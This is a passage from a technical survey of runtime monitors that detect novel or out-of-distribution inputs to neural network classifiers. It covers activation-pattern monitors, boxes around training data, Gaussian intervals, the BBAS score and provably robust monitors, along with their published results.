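where $u_j$ is column $j$ of $W_2$ and $w_j^\top$ is row $j$ of $W_1$. This is a matrix of rank one, meaning that it changes the output along a single direction. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove the general version and conclude that a small Hamming distance implies a subtle difference in what the network computes. But rank doesn't measure size, and a neuron with large weights can change the output a great deal.

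The engineer chooses $\gamma$ using a validation set of labeled images, which should resemble those in operation and need not include novel ones. The engineer starts at zero and raises $\gamma$ until a warning is likely to coincide with a wrong prediction.

### Storing the set in a decision diagram

Widening multiplies the number of patterns, so listing them one by one soon becomes impractical. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka store each set in a binary decision diagram, a data structure that engineers have long used to verify circuits. It works like a flowchart in which each node tests one bit and branches on 0 or 1, and every path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram keeps only one copy of identical parts and skips any test that doesn't affect the answer.

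For the set {001}, a lookup in the diagram tests the first bit and returns "not in the set" if it is 1. Otherwise it tests the second bit in the same way, and then the third, which must be 1. Because a lookup follows one path and tests each bit at most once, its time is at most proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of how many patterns the set holds.

An operation called existential quantification widens the set. Quantifying over a bit means accepting a pattern if some value of that bit would put it in the set, which frees the bit to be 0 or 1. Applied to {001}, it gives one result for each bit, with a dash for the freed position:

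- first bit: {-01}, which stands for 001 and 101
- second bit: {0-1}, which stands for 001 and 011
- third bit: {00-}, which stands for 000 and 001

The union of the three is {001, 101, 011, 000}, exactly the patterns within a Hamming distance of one from 001. A second round adds every pattern at distance two and leaves out only 110, which differs from 001 in every bit. For 40 neurons, two rounds take 80 quantifications per class, regardless of the number of patterns in the set. Freeing a bit also simplifies a diagram, because it no longer has to test that bit.

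The memory a diagram needs depends on the patterns and on the order in which it tests the bits. For the set of 40-bit patterns whose second half repeats the first, a diagram that tests each bit right before its copy needs about 60 nodes. One that tests the whole first half before the second needs more than a million, because it must distinguish every combination of the first 20 bits. Finding the best order is NP-complete, as the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues notes, so engineers use rules of thumb to reorder the bits before deployment.

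### Choosing which neurons to watch

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 variables, one per neuron. For larger layers, they watch only the neurons that most influence the class in question. They compute the derivative $\partial n_c / \partial n_i$ of the output $n_c$ for class $c$ with respect to each neuron $n_i$ in the layer, and keep the neurons for which its absolute value is large. For the last hidden layer, when no activation function follows the output neurons, this derivative is the weight connecting $n_i$ to $n_c$.

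Monitoring only some of the neurons also widens the accepted region, because the others may take any value. If a monitor checks 21 of 84 neurons, each stored pattern matches $2^{63}$ patterns of the whole layer. The selection also favors neurons that matter for the predicted class. The monitor would therefore leave out a neuron with almost no weight for "stop sign", even though that neuron might respond strongly to something that never appears on a stop sign.

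### Results on digits and traffic signs

The first test used an MNIST digit classifier with a 1.19% error rate on validation images. The monitor tracked all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer, which have about a trillion possible on-off patterns. Even at $\gamma = 0$, more than 92% of the validation images produced a pattern already recorded for the predicted class.

Cheng and colleagues published the first two result columns below. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of all errors that the monitor catches. It equals the warning rate times the share of warnings that are errors, divided by the overall error rate. At $\gamma = 0$, this is $0.0766 \times 0.1070 / 0.0119 \approx 0.69$.

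| γ | Images with a warning | Misclassified share of these | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

In a set of 10,000 images, these percentages correspond to 766 warnings at $\gamma = 0$, of which 82 are for actual errors and 684 are false alarms. At $\gamma = 2$ there are 60 warnings, 19 for actual errors and 41 false alarms. The network makes 119 errors, so the wider zone removes 94% of the false alarms but misses 100 errors instead of 37. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasize that nearly one in three warnings at $\gamma = 2$ points to an error, but for a car, the 84% of errors that cause no warning may matter more.

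The patterns carry information about errors. Warnings issued at random on 7.66% of images would catch 7.66% of the errors, so the monitor does about nine times better than chance at $\gamma = 0$ and about 27 times better at $\gamma = 2$. But the experiment didn't compare the monitor with a softmax threshold, so it doesn't show whether the monitor catches errors that such a threshold would miss. It also didn't test the monitor on novel images.

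The second test used a network that recognizes 43 kinds of German traffic signs and misclassified 3.27% of validation images. The monitor covered only the stop sign class and tracked 21 of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images that triggered a warning from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of those images that were misclassified rose from 10.13% to 54.54%.

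Widening did much less harm here. The percentages fit a set of 240 images, in which the warnings fell from 79 to 36, 17 and 11 as $\gamma$ rose, and the errors among them fell from 8 to 7, 7 and 6. Overall, the monitor raised 66 fewer false alarms and caught two fewer errors. But with so few images, one more error among the last 11 warnings would have raised the misclassified share by nine percentage points. The share of all errors caught can't be calculated, because the 3.27% error rate covers all 43 classes. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka also tried the monitor on a network that picks out the car ahead on a highway, but published no error rates for it.

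### Use on medical images

The decision-diagram monitor is part of *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), an open-source toolbox for the safety engineering of neural networks. The toolbox outlines a safety argument in which the monitor supports the claim that the network stays dependable in operation.

*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes using the toolbox to monitor a layer of 512 neurons in a network for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A few images produced patterns absent from the training record. The network classified these images with at least 92% confidence, so a softmax threshold of 0.9 would have accepted them all. The high confidence may still have been justified in some of these cases, because an unrecorded pattern doesn't make a diagnosis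 wrong.

For each new patient, the application also used the record to retrieve training images with similar patterns, so that a doctor could compare the cases and judge whether the network's answer made sense.

### Conflicting reports of the cost

Henzinger and colleagues compared the pattern monitor with their own, which records a range of values for each neuron. On the 40-neuron layer of an MNIST network, the pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. Their monitor took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check the images, even though it covered four layers instead of one. On a layer of 84 neurons, the pattern monitor ran out of memory while being built on a laptop with 8 gigabytes.

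The 8-second building time excludes the time spent sorting the training vectors into clusters, which was another 159 seconds for MNIST, so the comparison of building times is less one-sided than it looks. The 17 seconds for 10,000 images is 1.7 milliseconds per image, fast enough for a camera that delivers ten frames a second.

The memory failure is more serious. It suggests that the limit of 200 variables is optimistic for some sets of patterns, though it doesn't contradict the 2018 experiments, which never built a diagram for all 84 neurons of the traffic-sign layer. Henzinger and colleagues also describe checking whether a pattern is in the set as a satisfiability problem that is "expensive to decide", whereas Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka describe a lookup in linear time. The linear bound holds once the diagram exists, since each lookup only follows a path. Most of the computation and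 memory goes into building and storing the diagram.

### Keeping every pattern on a graphics processor

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, consider the 2018 method unable to scale to modern networks, and their design does not use the diagram. They store every training pattern as a row in one large array, or tensor, on a graphics processor (GPU). The GPU compares a new image's pattern with all the rows in parallel using XOR, which yields a 1 wherever two bits differ. The number of ones for each row is its Hamming distance from the new pattern, and the monitor warns if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

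With $\tau = \gamma$ and the same recorded patterns, this monitor accepts exactly the comfort zone of radius $\gamma$. A decision diagram stores the widened set in advance, whereas the GPU measures distances at every lookup, so the work per lookup grows with the number of training images. Memory is no longer a problem, since 50,000 patterns of 512 bits fit into 3.2 megabytes. The monitor also computes a nearest-neighbor score like that of Sun and colleagues, but with bits instead of real numbers.

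Convolutional layers need an extra step because they are large. A layer with 512 channels, each a grid of 28 by 28 values, would give a pattern of 401,408 bits. Olber and colleagues keep only the largest value in each channel, which leaves 512 numbers. They set a channel's bit to 1 if its number is above a chosen percentile for the layer, so the pattern records which channels respond most strongly. The monitor can also combine results from several layers by majority vote.

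The method took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50, two common image networks. A softmax threshold took 2 and 7 milliseconds, and the Mahalanobis distance took 217 and 86. In the paper's own tests, the method scored higher on average than the other detectors.

This design is harder to tune than the original. Olber and colleagues choose the layers, percentiles and thresholds using one collection of novel images, then test on a different collection. The supplementary material (2023) shows that accuracy depends heavily on these choices. For one layer of a VGG-16 network trained on clothing images, a percentile setting of 30 separated clothing from handwritten digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. At 90, the figures were 64% for digits and 79% for noise. Tuning the monitor on one kind of novelty would therefore have made it worse at detecting the other.

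The supplement also argues that bits may be enough for ReLU networks, because an image that leaves a neuron off has no effect on that neuron's weights during training. The pattern therefore records which neurons an image helped to train. This explains why the bits are informative, but the discarded magnitudes may also be informative.

### More than one bit per neuron

Dividing a neuron's values into more than two intervals restores some information about magnitude. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses three thresholds per neuron and encodes the four resulting intervals in two bits, as 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. In the toy data, a threshold of 0.39 on the second neuron distinguishes (0.05, 0.43) from all five recorded vectors.

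With these codes, Hamming distance no longer reflects distance in value. The neighboring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are two intervals apart, differ in only one. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with codes in which each higher interval changes one more bit to 1, such as 00, 01, 11 for three intervals or 000, 001, 011, 111 for four. The number of differing bits then equals the number of intervals between two values. These codes require more variables in the diagram. Three bits for each of 84 neurons makes 252 variables, above the practical limit of 200.

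Sateesan and Dushku implemented thermometer codes in a hardware monitor, TERMon. It compares each of eight summary values, such as the largest activation in one layer and the network's top probability, with 20 thresholds to produce a 160-bit string. For each class, it stores a pattern in which some bits are fixed and the rest are free. It reaches a decision in two clock cycles. TERMon reliably detected corrupted weights that damaged accuracy, but they found that, with false alarms limited to 1%, the eight values could not separate most novel images from familiar ones.

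Finer codes make pattern monitors similar to monitors that record ranges. If an engineer sets two of Cheng's thresholds at the smallest and largest values a neuron reached in training, every training value gets the code 10. A monitor that accepts only this code for every neuron checks whether each neuron's value stays within its training range.

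## Enclosing the training data in boxes

Henzinger and colleagues store these ranges as numbers, so they don't need the decision diagram. For each neuron, their monitor keeps the smallest and largest values the neuron took in training. The intervals of two neurons form a rectangle, and those of a whole layer form a box with one dimension per neuron. Program analysts have bounded program variables this way since the 1970s. Unlike on-off patterns, boxes don't depend on the activation function.

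### Building and checking the boxes

The engineer builds the monitor after training the network, usually from the same labeled images. Each class *y* takes three steps:

1. Run the training images of the class through the network, and record the feature vector of every image that the network classifies correctly.
2. Divide the recorded vectors into clusters of similar vectors.
3. For each cluster, store the minimum and maximum of every neuron.

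For a cluster $C$ of vectors from a layer of $d$ neurons, the third step gives the box

$$B(C) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \left[\min_{v \in C} v_i,\ \max_{v \in C} v_i\right]$$

In operation, the network predicts a class *y* for the new input, and the monitor checks the feature vector against only the boxes of that class, one at a time. It accepts as soon as it finds a box that contains the vector, and warns if there is none.

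For the second step, Henzinger and colleagues use k-means, which divides vectors into $k$ groups and tries to minimize the sum of squared distances to the group averages. The algorithm needs $k$ in advance, so they start with one group and add more until another would reduce the sum by less than a chosen fraction $\tau$. A small $\tau$ therefore produces many small boxes.

Once the clusters exist, building the boxes from $m$ vectors of dimension $d$ takes time proportional to $dm$. Checking a vector against one box takes at most $2d$ comparisons. Each box consists of $2d$ numbers, however many images went into it, so a layer of 512 neurons needs 1,024 numbers per box. An engineer can extend a box to include a new vector without having kept the old ones.

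By construction, the monitor accepts every input whose vector was used to build the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues report that leaving out misclassified training images seemed to reduce misses. To monitor several layers, they build one monitor per layer and accept an input only if every monitor accepts it. Each added layer can therefore catch more novel inputs but can also add false alarms.

### Where the boundary falls

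With a single cluster, the five toy vectors give the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. The box contains the new vector (0, 0.36) but excludes (0.05, 0.43) and (50, 400), both of which the pattern monitor accepted. It also contains the corner (0.04, 0.39), which combines both neurons' highest recorded values. No training input produced that combination, and its Mahalanobis distance is 2.70, compared with at most 1.84 for the training vectors.

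The table compares the box with two statistical monitors. One checks whether each neuron's value lies within 1.5 standard deviations of its mean, which gives the intervals −0.012 to 0.036 and 0.257 to 0.379. The other allows Mahalanobis distances up to 1.84, the lowest threshold that accepts all five training vectors.

| Feature vector | Box | 1.5-sigma intervals | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
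| (0, 0.36), new | accept | accept | accept (1.20) |
| (0.04, 0.30), training | accept | reject | accept (1.76) |
| (0, 0.39), training | accept | reject | accept (1.84) |
| (0.04, 0.39), corner | accept | reject | reject (2.70) |
| (0.012, 0.25) | reject | reject | accept (1.69) |
| (0.05, 0.43) | reject | reject | reject (3.93) |

The 1.5-sigma intervals reject two of the five training vectors. Widening them to two standard deviations admits all five, but the intervals then contain the entire box, including the corner. The ellipsoid rejects the corner but accepts (0.012, 0.25), which is outside the box because the second neuron never went below 0.27 in training, so neither the box nor the ellipsoid contains the other.

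Only extreme values affect a box, whereas every vector affects a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose the engineer records 95 more inputs, all with the vector (0.02, 0.33). The box stays the same, but the first neuron's standard deviation falls from 0.016 to 0.004, and its three-sigma interval shrinks to between 0.008 and 0.032, which excludes four of the original five vectors. A box therefore keeps rare but legitimate inputs inside its bounds. It also keeps bad data, so one mislabeled image with extreme values can greatly enlarge a box, even though it barely changes the average of thousands of images.

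The number of empty corners grows rapidly with the number of neurons. A box over 40 neurons has about a trillion corners, and 60,000 training images leave nearly all of them empty. The monitor therefore misses a novel input if each neuron stays within its usual range, even if that combination of values never occurred in training.

### Tests with withheld classes

Henzinger and colleagues trained each network on some of the classes in a dataset and tested it on all of them, so that the classes left out of training served as novel inputs. For example, the monitor for a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 should raise a warning on the digits 5 to 9. They varied the number of known classes from two upward, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs dataset. Their monitors tracked between 84 and 826 neurons in up to five layers.

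They compared the boxes with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, which are a special case of a box monitor. The thresholds did poorly when the network knew few classes, because the network tended to give extreme probabilities to novel images too. Using the thresholds and boxes together did not clearly improve on the boxes alone.

In a second version of the tests, Henzinger and colleagues also enclosed the test images of the known classes in the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, and in most cases the monitor still detected about as many novel images. They conclude that false alarms indicate too little training data and would stop once new data no longer enlarged the boxes. The traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, were furthest from that point. For these, they raised $\tau$ from 0.07 to 0.3, which gives fewer and larger boxes, and then enlarged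 each box by 10%.

How much enlargement a vector $v$ requires depends on its worst neuron. If a box has center $c$ and half-widths $r_i$, the box must grow by the factor

$$\max_i \frac{|v_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

to reach $v$. The toy box has its center at (0.02, 0.33) and half-widths of 0.02 and 0.06. For (0.05, 0.43), the two ratios are 1.5 and 1.67, so the box would have to grow by 67%. On MNIST with five known digits, an enlargement of 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues read this figure off the test images themselves, so fresh images might need a different one.

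They also tried shapes other than boxes. A ball has the same radius in every direction, which makes it too coarse for neurons with different ranges. An octagon adds diagonal limits to a box by bounding the sum and the difference of every pair of neurons. In the toy data, the sum of the two neurons is at most 0.39. At the corner it is 0.43, so the octagon excludes the corner and still contains all five training vectors and (0, 0.36).

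This precision takes much more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. On MNIST, octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes in four layers took 2 seconds and detected more novel images with fewer false alarms. But the number of layers also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shape. Boxes also have an advantage outside monitoring, because verification tools can use their bounds as assumptions in a proof about the network.

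### How many clusters

Clustering removes empty corners with less computation, but it can divide the data too finely. The best division of the five toy vectors into two clusters separates (0, 0.39) from the other four and reduces the sum of squares by 70%. The boxes are then a single point and [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.33]. They exclude the corner, but they also exclude (0, 0.36), which lies in the gap between them. With $\tau = 0.07$, clustering would continue until every vector had its own box and the monitor accepted only the recorded vectors.

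Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, proposed a way to measure how much space the clusters save. They draw one box around all $n$ vectors of a class and divide each of its sides into $n$ equal parts, which creates a grid of cells. The clustering coverage is the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. Their example has five vectors:

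- first cluster: (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8)
- second cluster: (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3)

The grid has 25 cells. The first cluster's box touches four of them and the second cluster's box touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%. The boxes fill 12.5% of the area, but the coverage is higher because it counts the whole of any cell that a box touches. Counting cells exactly is impractical when there are many neurons, since the boxes may overlap. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by adding up the cell counts of the boxes, and a lower bound by subtracting the overlap of each pair from that sum. On MNIST, the two bounds differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

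Coverage narrows the search for a good $\tau$ but doesn't determine the best one. It hardly changes when $\tau$ is near 0 or 1, so an engineer only has to try values in between. Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for an MNIST network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$, and used images of clothing as novel inputs. With large boxes, false alarms were rare but misses were common. Reducing $\tau$ cut the misses, and in most cases the number of accepted digits fell only when $\tau$ was below about 0.1. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, $\tau$ made no difference to the monitors on the last layer. Henzinger and colleagues had used one $\tau$ for all classes, and Wu and colleagues got better results by choosing it separately for each class.

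The best layer to monitor also varied. It was the output layer for MNIST but usually the fourth-to-last layer for Fashion-MNIST, and Wu and colleagues know of no rule for predicting which layer will be best.

Their monitor has a second set of boxes, drawn around training images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. If a new vector lies in both a box of correctly classified images and a box of misclassified ones, the monitor returns "uncertain". Any vector outside the boxes of correct images already triggers a warning, so the second set can only change an acceptance to "uncertain". Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network itself does not separate correct cases from incorrect ones. When the network is accurate, there are few misclassified images from which to build the second set. The MNIST network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training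 images correctly, which leaves about 144 errors, or roughly 14 per digit.

### Intervals with tolerated violations

A box monitor warns as soon as one neuron leaves its range. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, propose a monitor that warns only if too few neurons are within their ranges. For each class and neuron, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training values and set the range from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$.

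With intervals of this width, a monitor must tolerate some neurons falling outside their intervals. A neuron whose activation is normally distributed stays within two standard deviations of its mean for about 95% of familiar inputs. If 40 such neurons varied independently, at least one would leave its interval on about 84% of familiar inputs, so a monitor that required all 40 to stay inside would be useless.

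Voting also changes the shape of the accepted region. If the monitor uses the 1.5-sigma intervals of the toy data and tolerates one violation, all five training vectors pass, because the two that failed before have one violation each. The corner (0.04, 0.39) has two violations and triggers a warning, which is an improvement on the box. However, one neuron can now take any value if the other stays within its interval, so the accepted region is a cross with infinitely long arms and includes points such as (50, 0.30).

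Hashemi and colleagues compared this voting monitor with boxes by repeating the tests with withheld classes, setting the voting threshold so that both monitors had similar false-alarm rates. In most tests, voting detected about as many novel images as boxes did, or more, and on CIFAR-10 it detected clearly more. The researchers still considered both methods problematic for industrial use because some detection rates were low and some false-alarm rates were high.

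On MNIST, they also measured the effect of the layer. Their false-alarm rate is the share of warnings that were false, not the share of familiar images that caused a warning.

| Watched | Share of warnings that were false | Novel images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| Layer 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| Layer 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| Layer 8 (last) | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| Layers 6 to 8 | 7.5% | 79.5% |
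| Layers 5 to 8 | 9.8% | 80.0% |

Monitoring the last three layers together works better than monitoring any one of them alone. Adding layer 5 raises the detection rate by half a percentage point but makes the warnings less reliable.

The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is weak. Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of one randomly chosen neuron from each of twelve layers and judged by eye that the curves looked more Gaussian than uniform, though several didn't fit well. But the monitor doesn't need the assumption, since an engineer can calibrate the number of votes like any other score.

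The method works poorly for neurons that have two typical values. If a neuron is near 0 for half the images of a class and near 10 for the other half, its mean and standard deviation are both about 5. The two-sigma interval then runs from about −5 to 15 and includes many values that the neuron never takes. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) address this by first clustering the vectors of each class, as in the box monitor, and then computing means and standard deviations within each cluster. In the example, this gives one narrow interval around 0 and another around 10. They tested the combined method on CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images that the network misclassified.

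### Adding classes during operation

The monitors described so far stay fixed after training. A home robot, however, will keep encountering new objects, and a fixed monitor could raise the same warning about the same new vase every day. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) has a person supply the correct label after each warning and uses these labels to update both the network and the monitor.

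For this they replace the yes-or-no verdict of the box with a distance. If a cluster has the average vector $c$ and its box has half-widths $r_i$, the distance of a vector $v$ is

$$d(v) = \max_i \frac{|v_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

The monitor warns if the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class exceeds a threshold, initially 1. This distance is the enlargement factor from before, but measured from the average of the cluster, which usually isn't the center of the box. As a result, the monitor is no longer guaranteed to accept all the training data. In the toy data, the training vectors (0.04, 0.30) and (0, 0.39) have distances of 1.4 and 1.2, so the monitor rejects both at the initial threshold.

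The person's answer determines what happens next. If the network was right, the warning was a false alarm. Once fewer than 90% of warnings turn out to be correct, the monitor recalculates the cluster averages and raises the threshold $d^*$ for the class to

$$d^* + (d(v) - d^*) \cdot \frac{s^*}{s}$$

where $s$ is the number of labeled samples of the class so far, and $s^*$ is the number needed to learn a new class. With $s^* = 300$ and $s = 600$, a false alarm at a distance of 1.6 raises a threshold of 1 to 1.3. If the network was wrong, the image joins a collection for its true class. When that collection is large enough, Lukina and colleagues give a copy of the network a new output layer, retrain it to recognize the additional class, and build new clusters for the monitor.

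In the experiments, the network was initially trained on about half the classes, and each monitor could request a limited number of labels. The table gives the share of warnings that were correct. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

| Collection | Distance monitor | Box monitor | Softmax threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% | 70% |
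| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| EMNIST | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The distance monitor wasted fewer questions on four of the five collections, but the table doesn't measure whether it missed fewer novel images. On EMNIST, the network learned 42 of the 47 classes with the distance monitor and all 47 with either of the others. Novel images also made up about half of the total at the start, so even random warnings were right 48% of the time on MNIST.

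The updated networks reached a final accuracy of 97% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99% and 79% for networks trained on all ten classes from the beginning. Lukina and colleagues leave the original network in place and intend the updated copy as an aid to the monitor. They also assume that someone can answer in real time, which suits a household robot better than a car. An extended version, *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), adds a procedure that retrains the network before deployment so that the monitor detects more, without reducing the network's accuracy.

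### From boxes to a graded score

Machine learning researchers had already turned range violations into a score. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) multiply channel activations together to capture which channels respond together, and record the minimum and maximum of these products. A value outside its range adds its distance from the nearest limit, divided by the size of that limit, to the score (*A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources*, 2020). Values inside their range add nothing. The score worked well for images far from the training data, but poorly for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

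Sastry and Oore also tried means and variances instead of ranges, and found them less consistent. Hashemi and colleagues, however, had found that mean-based intervals matched or beat boxes. The results may differ because Hashemi and colleagues compared a vote that tolerates some violations with boxes that tolerate none, while Sastry and Oore used a graded score throughout.

In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues introduced Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), which does the same for clustered boxes and extends them to convolutional layers. These layers have too many neurons to bound one by one, and shifting the image by a few pixels would move activity from one neuron to another, so BBAS summarizes each channel by three numbers: its minimum, its maximum, and the fraction of positions at which it is active. It also includes the feature vector of the layer before the output, and scales everything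 except the fractions to a common length.

These summaries can contain thousands of numbers, and clustering works badly in so many dimensions. Yahiaoui and colleagues cluster the images using only part of this information, then draw the boxes in the full space. In a convolutional network they compare the active fractions, and in a fully connected ReLU network they compare on-off patterns by Hamming distance. Instead of k-means, they use a method that merges two clusters only if their most distant members are close together. This avoids long, thin clusters, which would produce loose boxes. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class, rounded down, so the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class form 70 clusters averaging about 71 images each.

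BBAS has two scores. The exceedance count is the number of values outside their intervals, and the exceedance distance is the sum of how far outside they are. Both take the lowest result across clusters. For the single toy box, the scores are as follows.

| Feature vector | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.36), new | 0 | 0 |
| (0.04, 0.39), corner | 0 | 0 |
| (0.012, 0.25) | 1 | 0.02 |
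| (0.05, 0.43) | 2 | 0.05 |
| (50, 0.30) | 1 | 49.96 |

A monitor that warns at any score above zero is equivalent to the original box monitor. Under the count, as under voting, (50, 0.30) appears only slightly abnormal, but its distance score is high. Neither score can flag a vector in the corner of a box, because every vector inside a box scores zero.

Small clusters make a graded score almost unavoidable, because a monitor that tolerated no violations would reject most familiar images. If a new value and $n$ recorded values are exchangeable, the new one falls outside the recorded range with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, since it would have to be the largest or the smallest. For a cluster of 71 images, this is 2.8%. The layer before the output of the CIFAR-10 network has 512 neurons, so an ordinary image could violate as many as 14 intervals on average in that layer alone.

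Both scores still depend on the predicted class, which is a problem when the network hesitates between two. BBAS can therefore calculate the score for every class and average the results, weighted by the softmax probabilities:

$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \cdot S_k(x)$$

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the image violates 2 intervals for cats and 12 for dogs. Averaging the violations, weighted by these probabilities, gives a score of 6, whereas the predicted class alone would give 2. The averaging made little difference on CIFAR-10 and helped most on ImageNet, where a thousand classes make confusion more likely.

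Monitoring more layers improves detection of some novel images and worsens detection of others. Yahiaoui and colleagues started with only the layer before the output and added convolutional layers one at a time, up to four. The AUROC rose from 92.5% to 95.5% for far images on CIFAR-10 but fell from 79.6% to 76.2% for near images on CIFAR-100. They attribute the drop to the earlier layers, which respond to edges, colors and textures that near images share with the training data. They settled on two convolutional layers for both CIFAR collections and one for ImageNet, and with these settings BBAS is competitive with the leading statistical scores.

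## Proving properties of the monitor and of the network behind it

A box monitor accepts every training image it recorded, but a slight change in lighting can move the same scene outside the box. Cheng found this on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. Enlarging the accepted region with validation images didn't solve the problem, because validation images are also only a small sample of the track's changing conditions. In the 2020 paper that introduced two-bit codes for neurons, Cheng therefore built a monitor that provably raises no warning on any input close enough to a training input.

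### Silence near the training data

For every training input, Cheng computes the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could take if every input value changed by at most Δ. The monitor then encloses these ranges instead of the single recorded vectors.

The ranges come from interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. Let $W_+$ be a layer's weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and $W_-$ the same matrix with its positive entries set to zero. If the layer's inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, its outputs lie between

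$$\underline{x}' = \sigma\left(W_+ \underline{x} + W_- \overline{x} + b\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{x}' = \sigma\left(W_+ \overline{x} + W_- \underline{x} + b\right)$$

where $b$ holds the layer's constants and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A negative weight turns a high input into a low output, so it swaps the two bounds.

For the toy training input (0.7, 0.2) with Δ = 0.05, the first input value ranges from 0.65 to 0.75 and the second from 0.15 to 0.25. The first neuron's weighted sum, $-0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$, is at least −0.2 · 0.75 + 0.8 · 0.15 = −0.03 and at most −0.2 · 0.65 + 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.07. ReLU raises the minimum to 0, so the neuron's output ranges from 0 to 0.07. The table gives the ranges for all five inputs.

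| Training input | First neuron | Second neuron | On-off pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0 to 0.07 | 0.285 to 0.375 | -1 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0 to 0.09 | 0.255 to 0.345 | -1 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0.225 to 0.315 | 01 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 0.255 to 0.345 | 01 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0 to 0.03 | 0.345 to 0.435 | -1 |

The box around these ranges is [0, 0.09] × [0.225, 0.435], almost four times the area of the plain box.

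For a pattern monitor, a neuron gets a 1 if its whole range is above the on-off threshold and a 0 if none of it is. If the range crosses the threshold, the neuron gets a dash, meaning it may be on or off. In the toy data this gives {01, 11}, the same set as the plain record. Widening by a Hamming distance of one admitted all four patterns because it lets any neuron flip, while Cheng's method lets a neuron vary only if a small perturbation might flip it.

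Cheng's lemma states that if the monitor warns about an input $x$, then no training input $x'$ satisfies

$$|x_j - x'_j| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } j$$

The proof is by contradiction. If such an $x'$ existed, the ranges computed for it would contain the feature vector of $x$. The accepted region contains all those ranges, so it would contain that vector too. An engineer can apply the perturbation at an inner layer instead of the input. The ranges then pass through fewer layers and stay narrower, but the lemma covers only inputs whose values at that layer are close, and these values may differ a lot even when the images look alike.

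The converse of the lemma is false, so an input that raises no warning isn't necessarily close to the training data. For example, the new box contains the vector (0.05, 0.43), which the plain box rejected. The input that produces this vector is about (0.87, 0.28), and its second value is 0.08 away from that of the nearest training input.

On the race track, the best plain monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of the images, and the robust version on 0.125%. At ten frames a second, that would be a false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. Cheng also created scenes missing from the training data, with darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, and reports that the robust monitor detected them about as often as the plain one. Cheng calls this evaluation preliminary and gives no detection rates, so it is uncertain whether the robust version misses more of these scenes.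 Some monitors Cheng tried raised no false alarms, but they hardly ever warned.

Loose bounds can contribute to the monitor's failure to raise a warning. Interval bound propagation treats the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the first toy neuron from the second. For the input (0.7, 0.2), interval propagation bounds the difference between 0.215 and 0.375. The true range is only 0.275 to 0.3375, because the perturbation that maximizes the first neuron doesn't minimize the second. After one additional layer, the computed range is already more than twice as wide as the true range, and the excess tends to grow with every layer. The lemma still holds with loose bounds, but the accepted region grows and the monitor misses more inputs it should flag. Cheng mentions two more precise methods, zonotopes and star sets, but used intervals.

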